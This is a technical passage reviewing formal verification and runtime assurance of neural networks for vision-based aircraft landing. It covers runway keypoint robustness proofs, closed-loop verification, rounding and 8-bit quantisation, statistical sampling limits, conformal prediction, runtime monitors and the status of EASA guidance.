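The points are the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. Their positions on the ground are known in advance. The camera takes pictures of 4,000 by 3,096 pixels, which software converts to greyscale and shrinks to 112 by 112. Each remaining pixel therefore covers a block of about 36 by 28 original pixels.

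A U-Net then looks for the points. It first shrinks the picture to recognise large structures, then enlarges the result to full size, while extra links carry fine detail across. Boeing's U-Net has 75 layers, about 2 million weights and biases and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. For each point it outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores for how likely each pixel is to show that point, and the system takes the highest-scoring pixel as the point's location.

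The last step, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), is ordinary geometry and needs no training. If a point lies x metres to the right of the camera's axis and z metres ahead, it appears f·x/z pixels to the right of the picture's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The same holds for the vertical direction. A common PnP method looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σ ‖pᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

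where Xᵢ is a point's known position on the ground, pᵢ is the pixel the network chose for it, and π is the camera formula. The 16 points supply 32 pixel coordinates, while the pose has only six unknowns, three for position and three for angles. The solver can therefore average out small errors, but a badly misplaced point can still spoil the result.

How much a pixel error matters depends on the errors in the other points. Suppose the camera has a 60° field of view, so its focal length f is about 97 pixels, and a runway 40 metres wide begins 485 metres ahead. Its near edge is then 8 pixels wide. If the network places both near corners one pixel too far out, the edge looks 10 pixels wide, and the distance calculated from those two points alone falls to 388 metres. If it places both corners one pixel too far left, the width and the calculated distance stay the same. The shift would instead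 change the solver's estimate of the camera's direction by about 0.6° or its sideways position by 5 metres, depending on the other points.

### Every point on exactly the same pixel

Kouvaros and colleagues did not include PnP in their verification. They required that for every image x in the ball and every point i from 1 to 16,

keyᵢ(x) = keyᵢ(x₀)

where keyᵢ is the pixel with the highest value in heatmap i. Each point is in effect a label with 12,544 possible values, one for each pixel. To prove an image robust, the verifier has to show that none of the 12,543 rival pixels can overtake the chosen one in any of the 16 heatmaps, which makes about 200,000 comparisons. The Airbus classifier needed three. As with labels, the property compares the network only with itself, so a point that starts in the wrong place passes if it stays there.

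They picked 20 images at random and gave Venus three hours per query.

| Change | Largest change | Robust | Non-robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
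| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The paper defines a contrast change as multiplying the picture by α, with α between, for example, −0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying by such small numbers would turn every picture almost black, so the factor was presumably 1 + α.

Based on the noise results, an image's robustness limit could be anywhere between 10⁻⁸ and 0.001, a 100,000-fold range, and 10⁻⁸ is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually calculate with. Brightness and contrast changes each depend on a single number, and Venus settled all of those queries, as Marabou did for brightness on the Airbus network.

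Two images fail when the brightness changes by 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change a hundred times larger makes only two more fail, so the network is not generally sensitive to brightness. In the first two images, a runway point may lie almost on the border between two pixels with nearly equal heatmap values. Any small change can then switch the choice to the neighbouring pixel.

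With 16 points, near-ties should be common. Suppose a slight change can move the peak of each heatmap by a hundredth of a pixel in any direction. A point can then jump to the next pixel only if its peak is that close to a pixel border. Each of the 32 coordinates has a 2% chance of this, so if they are independent, about 48% of images contain at least one point that can jump. All of these images would count as non-robust, although moving one point in 16 to the next pixel would barely change the PnP pose estimate.

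The paper concludes that the network is likely to cause errors in the computed pose during deployment, because people often can't tell the counterexamples from the originals. The tests don't establish this, since the paper reports neither how far the points moved nor what pose PnP computed from them. A point that moved one pixel is counted the same as one that jumped to the far end of the runway.

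### Noise close to the runway points

Kouvaros and colleagues also confined the noise to square or rectangular neighbourhoods around the 16 points, with sizes from 2 to 64. At a limit of 0.01, every image was robust when the neighbourhoods had size 2, and no image was robust at size 64. If the size is the length of a side in pixels, 16 neighbourhoods of 2 by 2 contain at most 64 pixels, or 0.5% of the picture, while just one 64 by 64 neighbourhood covers a third of it.

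They consider this more realistic because parts of a scene may be hard to see, but fog or dirt that hid a marking would change its pixels by much more than 0.01. The result is better evidence of how the network adds up small changes. The network withstands noise of 0.01 on a few pixels right next to the points, but noise of 0.001 across the whole picture is enough to move a point in at least eight of the 20 images.

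### A condition on all the points together

A landing system needs an accurate pose, so a better property would allow any pixel errors that leave the pose accurate enough. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a condition of this kind. They collect the horizontal and vertical errors of all the points in one list δv and require

P δv ≤ b

where each row of the matrix P and the list b is a linear inequality that can involve every point.

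In the runway example above, let L and R be the sideways errors of the two near corners, in whole pixels. If the distance estimate tolerates a change of one pixel in the runway's width, the condition is −1 ≤ R − L ≤ 1. Both corners can then move three pixels left, though a second inequality could limit that movement if the sideways position matters too. An earlier method, which Luo and Liu use as their baseline, gives each point its own rectangle of permitted errors. Every combination of errors from these rectangles has to be acceptable, so if the left corner may move one pixel either way, the right corner may not move at all. With many points and a tight tolerance, the rectangles can shrink to single pixels, which makes the condition the same as the Boeing property.

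The verifier computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the permitted pictures. An integer program then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest pixels break the joint condition. If there are none, the network is robust. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the set can also contain heatmaps that the network could not produce. The method is therefore sound but not complete.

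Luo and Liu tested the method on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of an airplane parked at an airport, not on pictures of a runway. Their network marks 23 points on the airplane and has about 657,000 weights and biases. The integer program would need a yes-or-no variable for every pixel of every heatmap, 94,208 in all. Removing pixels that can never be the highest in their heatmap reduces the number to about 50 in the easier cases.

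The next table gives their results for brightness changes of up to two grey levels. Each row counts only images whose points were accurate enough before the change. The last column shows how many images passed a test on 100 random pictures from the permitted set.

| Permitted pose error | Proved with the joint condition | Proved with separate rectangles | Passed random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 198 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
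| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 of 198 | 0 of 198 | 198 of 198 |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 121 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 190 of 190 |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 7 of 97 | 0 of 97 | 86 of 97 |

The joint condition makes a large difference at the two middle tolerances and takes about as long as the separate rectangles, roughly a minute per image. At the tightest tolerance it proves only 7 images, while 86 pass the random tests. A brightness change varies only one number, so 100 samples cover the possibilities closely, and the true figure is probably near 86. Most of the gap must then come from loose bounds.

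Luo and Liu also pasted people and vehicles into the pictures. The permitted set contains the original, up to four altered pictures and all blends of them. The blending weights add to one, so the set includes a half-transparent person but not two fully visible people from two altered pictures. With four altered pictures and the loosest tolerance, the method proved 194 of 200 images robust when the objects lay beside the airplane, and 65 of 126 when they overlapped it. Luo and Liu infer that the network is more vulnerable to changes on the airplane itself, but looser bounds could also explain the difference, because all 126 images passed the random tests.

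A linear approximation of the geometry converts the pose tolerance into the inequalities, so a proof guarantees the limits on the pixel errors exactly but the limits on the pose only approximately. Applying the method to Boeing's network would show how many of its failures matter for the pose, but the bounds would have to stay tight through 1.6 million non-linear elements.

### Verifying the landing itself

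An accurate pose estimate from one picture does not guarantee a safe landing, because each estimate affects how the aircraft steers, and steering affects what the camera sees next. Closed-loop verification covers this cycle, so it needs a mathematical description of how the picture depends on the aircraft's position, which pixel balls don't provide.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera as a ReLU network, with weights calculated from geometry instead of training. It represents the runway as two straight edge lines, and a pixel is on if a line crosses one of its four sides. Perspective requires division, which ReLUs can't reproduce exactly. The paper avoids the division by describing the aircraft's state as the positions of the runway lines' endpoints in the image. Whether a line crosses a pixel's side then depends only on the signs of a few weighted sums, which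 68 ReLUs can check for each pixel and line.

They join this camera network to the controller, a network with two layers of 128 neurons that turns a picture directly into a rate of pitch, without computing a pose. The combined network takes a handful of numbers as input instead of pixels. Verification then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the possible states into 16³ = 4,096 cubes and calculate which cubes the aircraft can reach from each one.
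2. Find the largest μ for which the aircraft stays out of an unsafe region, as long as the controller's command anywhere in a cube differs by at most μ from its command at the centre.
3. Use an ordinary neural network verifier to check that the command stays within μ in every cube.

The last step is a robustness query like those for labels, and it took 76 seconds per cube on average. The paper reports that the controller is safe. It gives times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, but doesn't state whether the researchers checked the rest, which would take a little over three days at that speed.

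The simplifications are severe. The images have 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, and show only the runway's edges. There is no image noise or wind. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, always points towards the runway and controls only its pitch. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method can't handle image noise and that more pixels make it slower.

The tested property is also far weaker than a safe landing. The aircraft must avoid a region around one state, 800 metres along the runway axis at an altitude of 200 metres with a pitch of 1 radian, or 57°. The paper gives formulas for reaching the ground with level pitch and for landing before the runway ends, but the experiment doesn't test them. The search for unsafe paths covers 20 steps, or two seconds of flight if each step is one sampling period of 0.1 seconds. The largest μ was 1.1, and since the command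 is in radians per second, the controller could deviate by 63° per second and still pass.

### Later work on closed-loop landing

The same research group has since focused on guaranteeing the accuracy of the pose estimate. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) describes how to design networks with proven limits on the error of the estimated position. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends this to pictures that contain other objects. The later paper's guarantee holds if the whole target is visible, clearly different poses produce different pictures, and noise changes no more than a set number of pixels.

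In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate a set of poses that must contain the true one. They divide all possible poses into boxes and work out in advance which pixels each box could turn on. When a picture arrives, they discard the boxes that don't fit it and narrow down the rest. The method also relies on black-and-white pictures, and it assumes that noise never turns off pixels along the target's edges. A controller could use this set directly by choosing only actions that are safe for every pose in it.

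In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) study a more realistic landing system but do not prove anything about the network itself. The system finds runway points, computes the pose and guides the aircraft down a 3° slope from 2,300 metres away. They say its vision software is well beyond what network verifiers can handle, so they estimate from samples how far the computed pose can be from the true one. They call this estimate a "perception contract" and prove that, if it holds, the aircraft lands safely in a given range of lighting conditions. The method also identifies conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

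That "if" matters because the samples show only that the contract usually holds. By the paper's formula, about 34,500 samples are enough to estimate how often it holds, within one percentage point and with 99.9% confidence. If the true share were 99%, an approach from 2,300 metres at 70 metres per second, filmed at 30 frames per second, would include about ten frames that break the contract. The aircraft might well still land safely, but the proof wouldn't cover that approach.

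*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) applies a similar reachability analysis to an air taxi that lands vertically. It concludes that the aircraft stays clear of obstacles and lands within the pad, including when a camera has to find the pad. The researchers removed some instances by hand because they judged that these did not reflect how the real vehicle behaves, so the result depends on that judgement.

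Better camera models could narrow the gap between these approaches. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, let each object in a picture move separately, which NNLander-VeriF can't do. They tested this on standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a network to generate the camera's pictures from the vehicle's state and physical conditions such as lighting. Using colour pictures, they settled more than 80% of the possible states for a car braking in an emergency. Such a proof applies to the real vehicle only as far as the generated pictures match the real ones. Akinwande and colleagues call closed-loop verification with cameras "largely open", and their only aircraft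 test measures how well the model reproduces pictures taken while taxiing.

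## How far can a robust verdict serve as safety evidence?

A proof of robustness covers one image and small perturbations of it, and assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers. An aircraft runs a rounded version of the network on images that nobody has verified. A manufacturer who wants to use such proofs as safety evidence therefore has to show that the rounding is harmless and that the verified images represent those the aircraft will encounter in flight. European regulators want evidence of robustness, but their detailed rules for AI were still proposals in September 2026.

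### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Network software usually stores each number in 32 bits, which leaves gaps between the numbers it can represent. The gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ between 0.5 and 1, and it halves each time the numbers halve. Kouvaros and colleagues obtained 20 proofs for runway points at ε = 10⁻⁸. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, any value above 0.125 is at least about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ from its nearest 32-bit neighbour, so a perturbation of at most ε can't change it. These proofs therefore cover changes only in pixels with values of 0.125 or less, and the proofs at 10⁻¹³ cover changes only in pixels that are practically black.

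Rounding also affects what the network calculates. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so adding 0.00000004 to 1 rounds back to 1, and adding it a second time still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.00000012. Processors and software libraries add up a neuron's products in different orders, so two computers can give slightly different scores for the same picture.

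For a neuron with 75 weights, as in the first layer of Boeing's classifier, the standard worst-case limit on the rounding error is 75 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the total size of the products. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and every pixel is at full brightness, the limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Noise of 10⁻⁸ can change the same sum by at most 3.75 × 10⁻⁸, about 450 times less than rounding can, while noise of 10⁻⁴ can change it by up to 3.75 × 10⁻⁴, about 22 times more. Rounding is therefore a serious problem for the proofs at 10⁻⁸ and a much smaller one for those at 10⁻⁴, although the errors can build up from layer to layer.

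Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but both the verification tools and the software that runs the networks round numbers. α,β-CROWN, for example, calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so rounding error could lead it to find that the margin can't fall below 0.0000001 when the true minimum is negative.

Engineers can guard against rounding errors, both on the aircraft's computer and in the verifier, by requiring the margin m (the label's score minus a rival label's score) to exceed a small positive threshold. Suppose they have shown that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes no score by more than 0.004, so m changes by at most 0.008. They can then have the verifier search for pictures with m ≤ 0.01 instead of m ≤ 0. If it proves that there are none, the label is also stable on the aircraft, with 0.002 to spare for the verifier's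 own rounding. This doesn't help with near-ties, such as a runway point on the border between two pixels, because the true margin there is too small.

### The version installed on the aircraft

The network on the aircraft may differ from the verified one by more than rounding in the last digit. To save memory and time, engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit whole numbers. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the 8-bit values are about 0.0008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.0004. With 75 pixels at full brightness, the neuron's sum could change by 0.03, about eight times the change that noise of 0.001 could cause in the example above.

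The 8-bit network is a different network, so the original proof doesn't cover it, even though most of the changes from the conversion cancel out in practice and the 8-bit network may be just as accurate. The engineers have to verify the 8-bit version itself or prove a limit on how far its scores can differ from the original's.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has one objective for checking the trained model against its requirements and another for checking the inference model, the version that engineers have prepared for use. A proof that covers only the trained model would therefore not meet the objective for the inference model.

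### Borderline counterexamples

The yearly verification competition needs a rule for deciding which counterexamples are real despite rounding. In earlier years, the organisers accepted pictures that exceeded a query's limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the two-pixel network, the label is stable up to ε = 0.075, so a verifier can prove it stable at 0.07499. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit a picture whose pixels differ from the original by 0.07509, which changes the label but lies outside the ball being verified.

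For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs, so a counterexample must now lie exactly within the ball. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and ignore the tool's own output. If the computed scores violate the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and each tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, compared with the ten it earns for a correct answer. If the scores fall short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its ten points, but the tools that claimed a proof lose nothing.

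With these scores, guessing "robust" raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. This threshold applies only if another tool would expose the wrong guesses, and the results for vision transformers and the YOLO benchmark suggest that wrong guesses often go undetected.

A fixed environment makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it also uses rounded numbers. Because of rounding, an image very close to the decision boundary may be a counterexample on one computer and not on another. It is fair for a competition not to penalize a tool for such a case, but the cautious choice in a safety argument is to run the image on the aircraft's own computer and count it as a failure even if the label only almost changes.

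### Proofs that a second program can check

When two tools in the competition disagree, only the one that reports a counterexample has to produce evidence. If a verifier writes out its proofs, as Marabou can, someone can check its "robust" verdicts too. The proof checker uses the multipliers in the proof to derive a contradiction, and it can do the arithmetic in exact fractions.

The verifier's rounding therefore does little harm, since errors in its arithmetic can't make a correct checker accept a false proof. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.06, a counterexample with p active would need a p at least 0.03 higher than the pixels allow. If the verifier had used a multiplier of 0.99 instead of 1, the checker would get a gap of 0.0297, which is still a contradiction. In a proof with many equations, badly wrong multipliers would leave no contradiction, and the checker would reject the proof.

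EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, applies a similar principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk. Neural network verifiers aren't usually AI-based, but the same principle is a reason to prefer those that come with a small, well-tested checker.

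The checker confirms only that a set of equations has no solution. Someone still has to check that the equations describe the network on the aircraft and that the picture and ε are the intended ones.

### From verified pictures to flights

A camera in flight will practically never record a picture that lies inside a verified ball. To fall inside one of the Airbus balls at ε = 0.05, a new picture would have to match a test picture to within 0.05 in all 1,024 pixels. The proofs can therefore support only a statistical inference about flights, and only if the test pictures are a random sample of what the camera will record.

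If every picture in such a sample of 20 is robust, as in the Boeing study at ε = 0.0001, up to about 14% of all pictures could still be non-robust, at 95% confidence. For larger samples in which every picture is robust, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures, so 1,000 proofs would lower it to 0.3%.

Aviation targets are far stricter. *DEM* (Katz, Levy et al., 2024) cites guidance that limits the probability of the most severe failures to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. To show by sampling that fewer than one picture in a billion is non-robust, a manufacturer would have to prove about three billion sampled pictures robust. At 100 seconds per proof, this would take one computer about 9,500 years.

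The two numbers measure different things. Ordinary noise usually doesn't change the label, even for a non-robust picture. A system that combines many frames or has a second sensor may also tolerate a wrong label. On the other hand, a robust picture can have a wrong label, and frames from the same flight tend to fail together. A thousand pictures from 50 flights may provide little more evidence than 50 independent observations.

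The share of robust pictures can also be lower in some conditions than it is overall. If 30 of the 1,000 pictures show dusk and all 30 are robust, up to about 10% of dusk pictures in general could still be non-robust. A manufacturer would need enough pictures from each part of the operational design domain, the conditions for which it declares the system fit. EASA's paper suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

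### What aviation authorities ask for

Manufacturers normally develop aircraft software under the DO-178 standard, which has five levels of strictness. Level A is for software whose failure may kill people. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, consider such standards insufficient for AI because developers train these systems on data instead of deriving them from written requirements. Katz and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had discussed certifying networks to levels D and C, but none had reached level A. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still gave level C as the highest level anyone had shown to be compatible with ordinary development rules, in a few applications including runway sign recognition.

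The table shows the status of the main new documents in September 2026.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force since 1 August 2024 | binding, with obligations that apply in phases |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | advisory |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | proposed |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | draft |
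| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | forthcoming | in preparation |

EASA's concept paper covers robustness in the most detail. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks in Issue 02 for evidence that a model is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including rare and extreme cases. It also asks for numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA concedes that the limits from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, renumbers these objectives and extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation, where a human may be absent during operation.

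The rules are at an earlier stage. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, uses Issue 02 as its basis, so the robustness objectives may well become binding. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper doesn't list that proposal among its recent work.

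EASA presents formal methods as one possible way to meet its objectives. In its summary of ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, EASA concludes that these methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness for several objectives in Issue 02, but the project's report doesn't recommend a particular method or tool. Elboher and colleagues read EASA's documents as saying that network verification will probably become an accepted means of compliance, although EASA considers current techniques limited in the network sizes and kinds of property they can handle. EASA's September paper includes robustness testing in AI assurance but doesn't specify a value for ε or the share of images that a manufacturer must prove robust.

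Christensen and colleagues say the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, but they take their detailed objectives from EASA alone. Katz and colleagues report that both authorities consider conventional software guidelines such as DO-178 inapplicable to neural networks.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, describe an earlier safety argument for a collision-avoidance system. The argument follows the standard's draft objectives and includes formal verification as evidence. Such an industry standard normally matters for certification once an authority accepts it as a way to meet the authority's rules.

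### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to add a safety margin to its future outputs. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two YOLO detectors that draw a box around a runway. The next stage of the landing system looks for the runway's corners inside that box, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the position estimate.

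They compared predicted and true boxes on a set of calibration pictures and measured how far the runway stuck out beyond each side of the predicted box. For each side, they then chose a margin large enough for 92.5% of those pictures. If new pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration pictures, each margin is too small in at most 7.5% of cases, so at least one of the four is too small in at most 30%. The enlarged box therefore contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time.

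On test pictures, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, for boxes about 190 to 200 pixels across. Without the margins, both detectors scored above 96 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but 0.8 and 1.3 on a stricter score that counts a box only if it contains the whole runway. The margins raised the stricter scores to between 53 and 57.

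This guarantee concerns the true runway, whereas a robustness proof only compares the network's outputs with each other. But the guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. If half the pictures showed nearby runways and half showed distant ones, success rates of 95% on the nearby runways and 50% on the distant ones would still average above 70%. Zouzou and colleagues also warn that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the operating conditions, so calibrating in clear weather provides no guarantee in fog.

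A failure rate of 30% is also very high for a landing. To guarantee 99.9% with this method, the calibration set needs at least 3,999 pictures, because each side may fail only once in 4,000 cases. The study's test set had 2,315. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would take about four billion pictures, so conformal prediction has the same problem as sampling proved pictures.

### Checking results during the flight

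Marabou took an average of 315 seconds per proof on the Airbus network at ε = 0.05, far too slow to verify each picture as it arrives. Simpler checks are fast enough. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers look for signals that don't fit the others.

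One system uses a network to locate the four runway corners and estimate its likely error for each. The average error is 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network design. The system calculates the aircraft's pose from the corners, then works out where the corners should appear from that pose. If no pose fits all four, at least one corner must be wrong. The system runs 30 to 60 times a second on a laptop.

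To decide how much mismatch is too much, the monitor divides each mismatch by the network's estimated error, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fact that the pose was fitted to the same corners. The four corners supply eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two independent checks. If the error estimates are right, the total exceeds a threshold s with probability e^(−s/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 pictures, or about one every 33 seconds at 30 pictures a second if their errors are independent. (The algorithm as printed rejects the consistent results instead of the inconsistent ones, but the text describes the right rule.)

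Valentin and colleagues found that the network was slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its error estimates by about 20%. Without that correction, the false alarm rate at this threshold would be about eight times higher.

Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, a mistake the network had made in one picture. The faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, but the paper gives no detection rate and tests no other fault. Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that the monitor can miss some errors. If all four corners shift a few pixels to the left, they almost perfectly match the view from a camera turned slightly to the right, so the mismatch stays small and the monitor accepts a wrong pose.

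Katz and colleagues propose DEM, a runtime check for classifiers that makes many randomly altered copies of each incoming picture and counts how many get the same label. If too few do, it passes the picture to a human expert. The idea is that an adversarial example lies in a small pocket of wrong labels, so random changes often move it out. The researchers choose the size of the changes and the threshold beforehand, using correctly labelled pictures and successful attacks.

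The DEM paper reports that, in tests on standard image classifiers, the method caught adversarial examples in some classes often enough to meet aviation requirements. But showing a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ would take billions of test cases. DEM may also miss ordinary mistakes, because a vehicle that the network confidently calls an aircraft can keep that wrong label under random noise. During a landing, a human expert would have little time to examine an image.

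### Storing the cases a network gets wrong

When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can check it everywhere. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. For both, a table already contains the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible situations, but such tables are too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers trained networks to reproduce these tables, compared the two at every grid point and put the points where a network was wrong into a smaller table. In operation, the combined system, which they call a safety net, checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

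| System | Grid points | Correct from the network alone | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network just requires a larger table of exceptions. Christensen and colleagues conclude that this meets several of EASA's objectives by design, but that is their own assessment, and the objectives come from advisory guidance.

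The guarantee applies only to the grid points, and the system rounds each real situation to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so its advice may be for a bearing that is off by up to 4.5°. Christensen and colleagues add that the full collision-avoidance systems would have far more grid points than these simplified versions.

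An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover the space between grid points. Its designers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and ran verifiers on each to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout the box. Where the verifiers couldn't confirm this, the designers stored the table's entries. An undecided query therefore takes up some memory but leaves no gap in the safety argument.

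This method doesn't work for camera networks because it needs a correct answer for every possible input. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images of the size Airbus used, and nobody has a table of which ones show a vehicle. Boeing's landing assistant is a better candidate because it has only eight inputs. With ten values each, they would make 100 million grid points, and a simulator could supply the correct answers, though the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.
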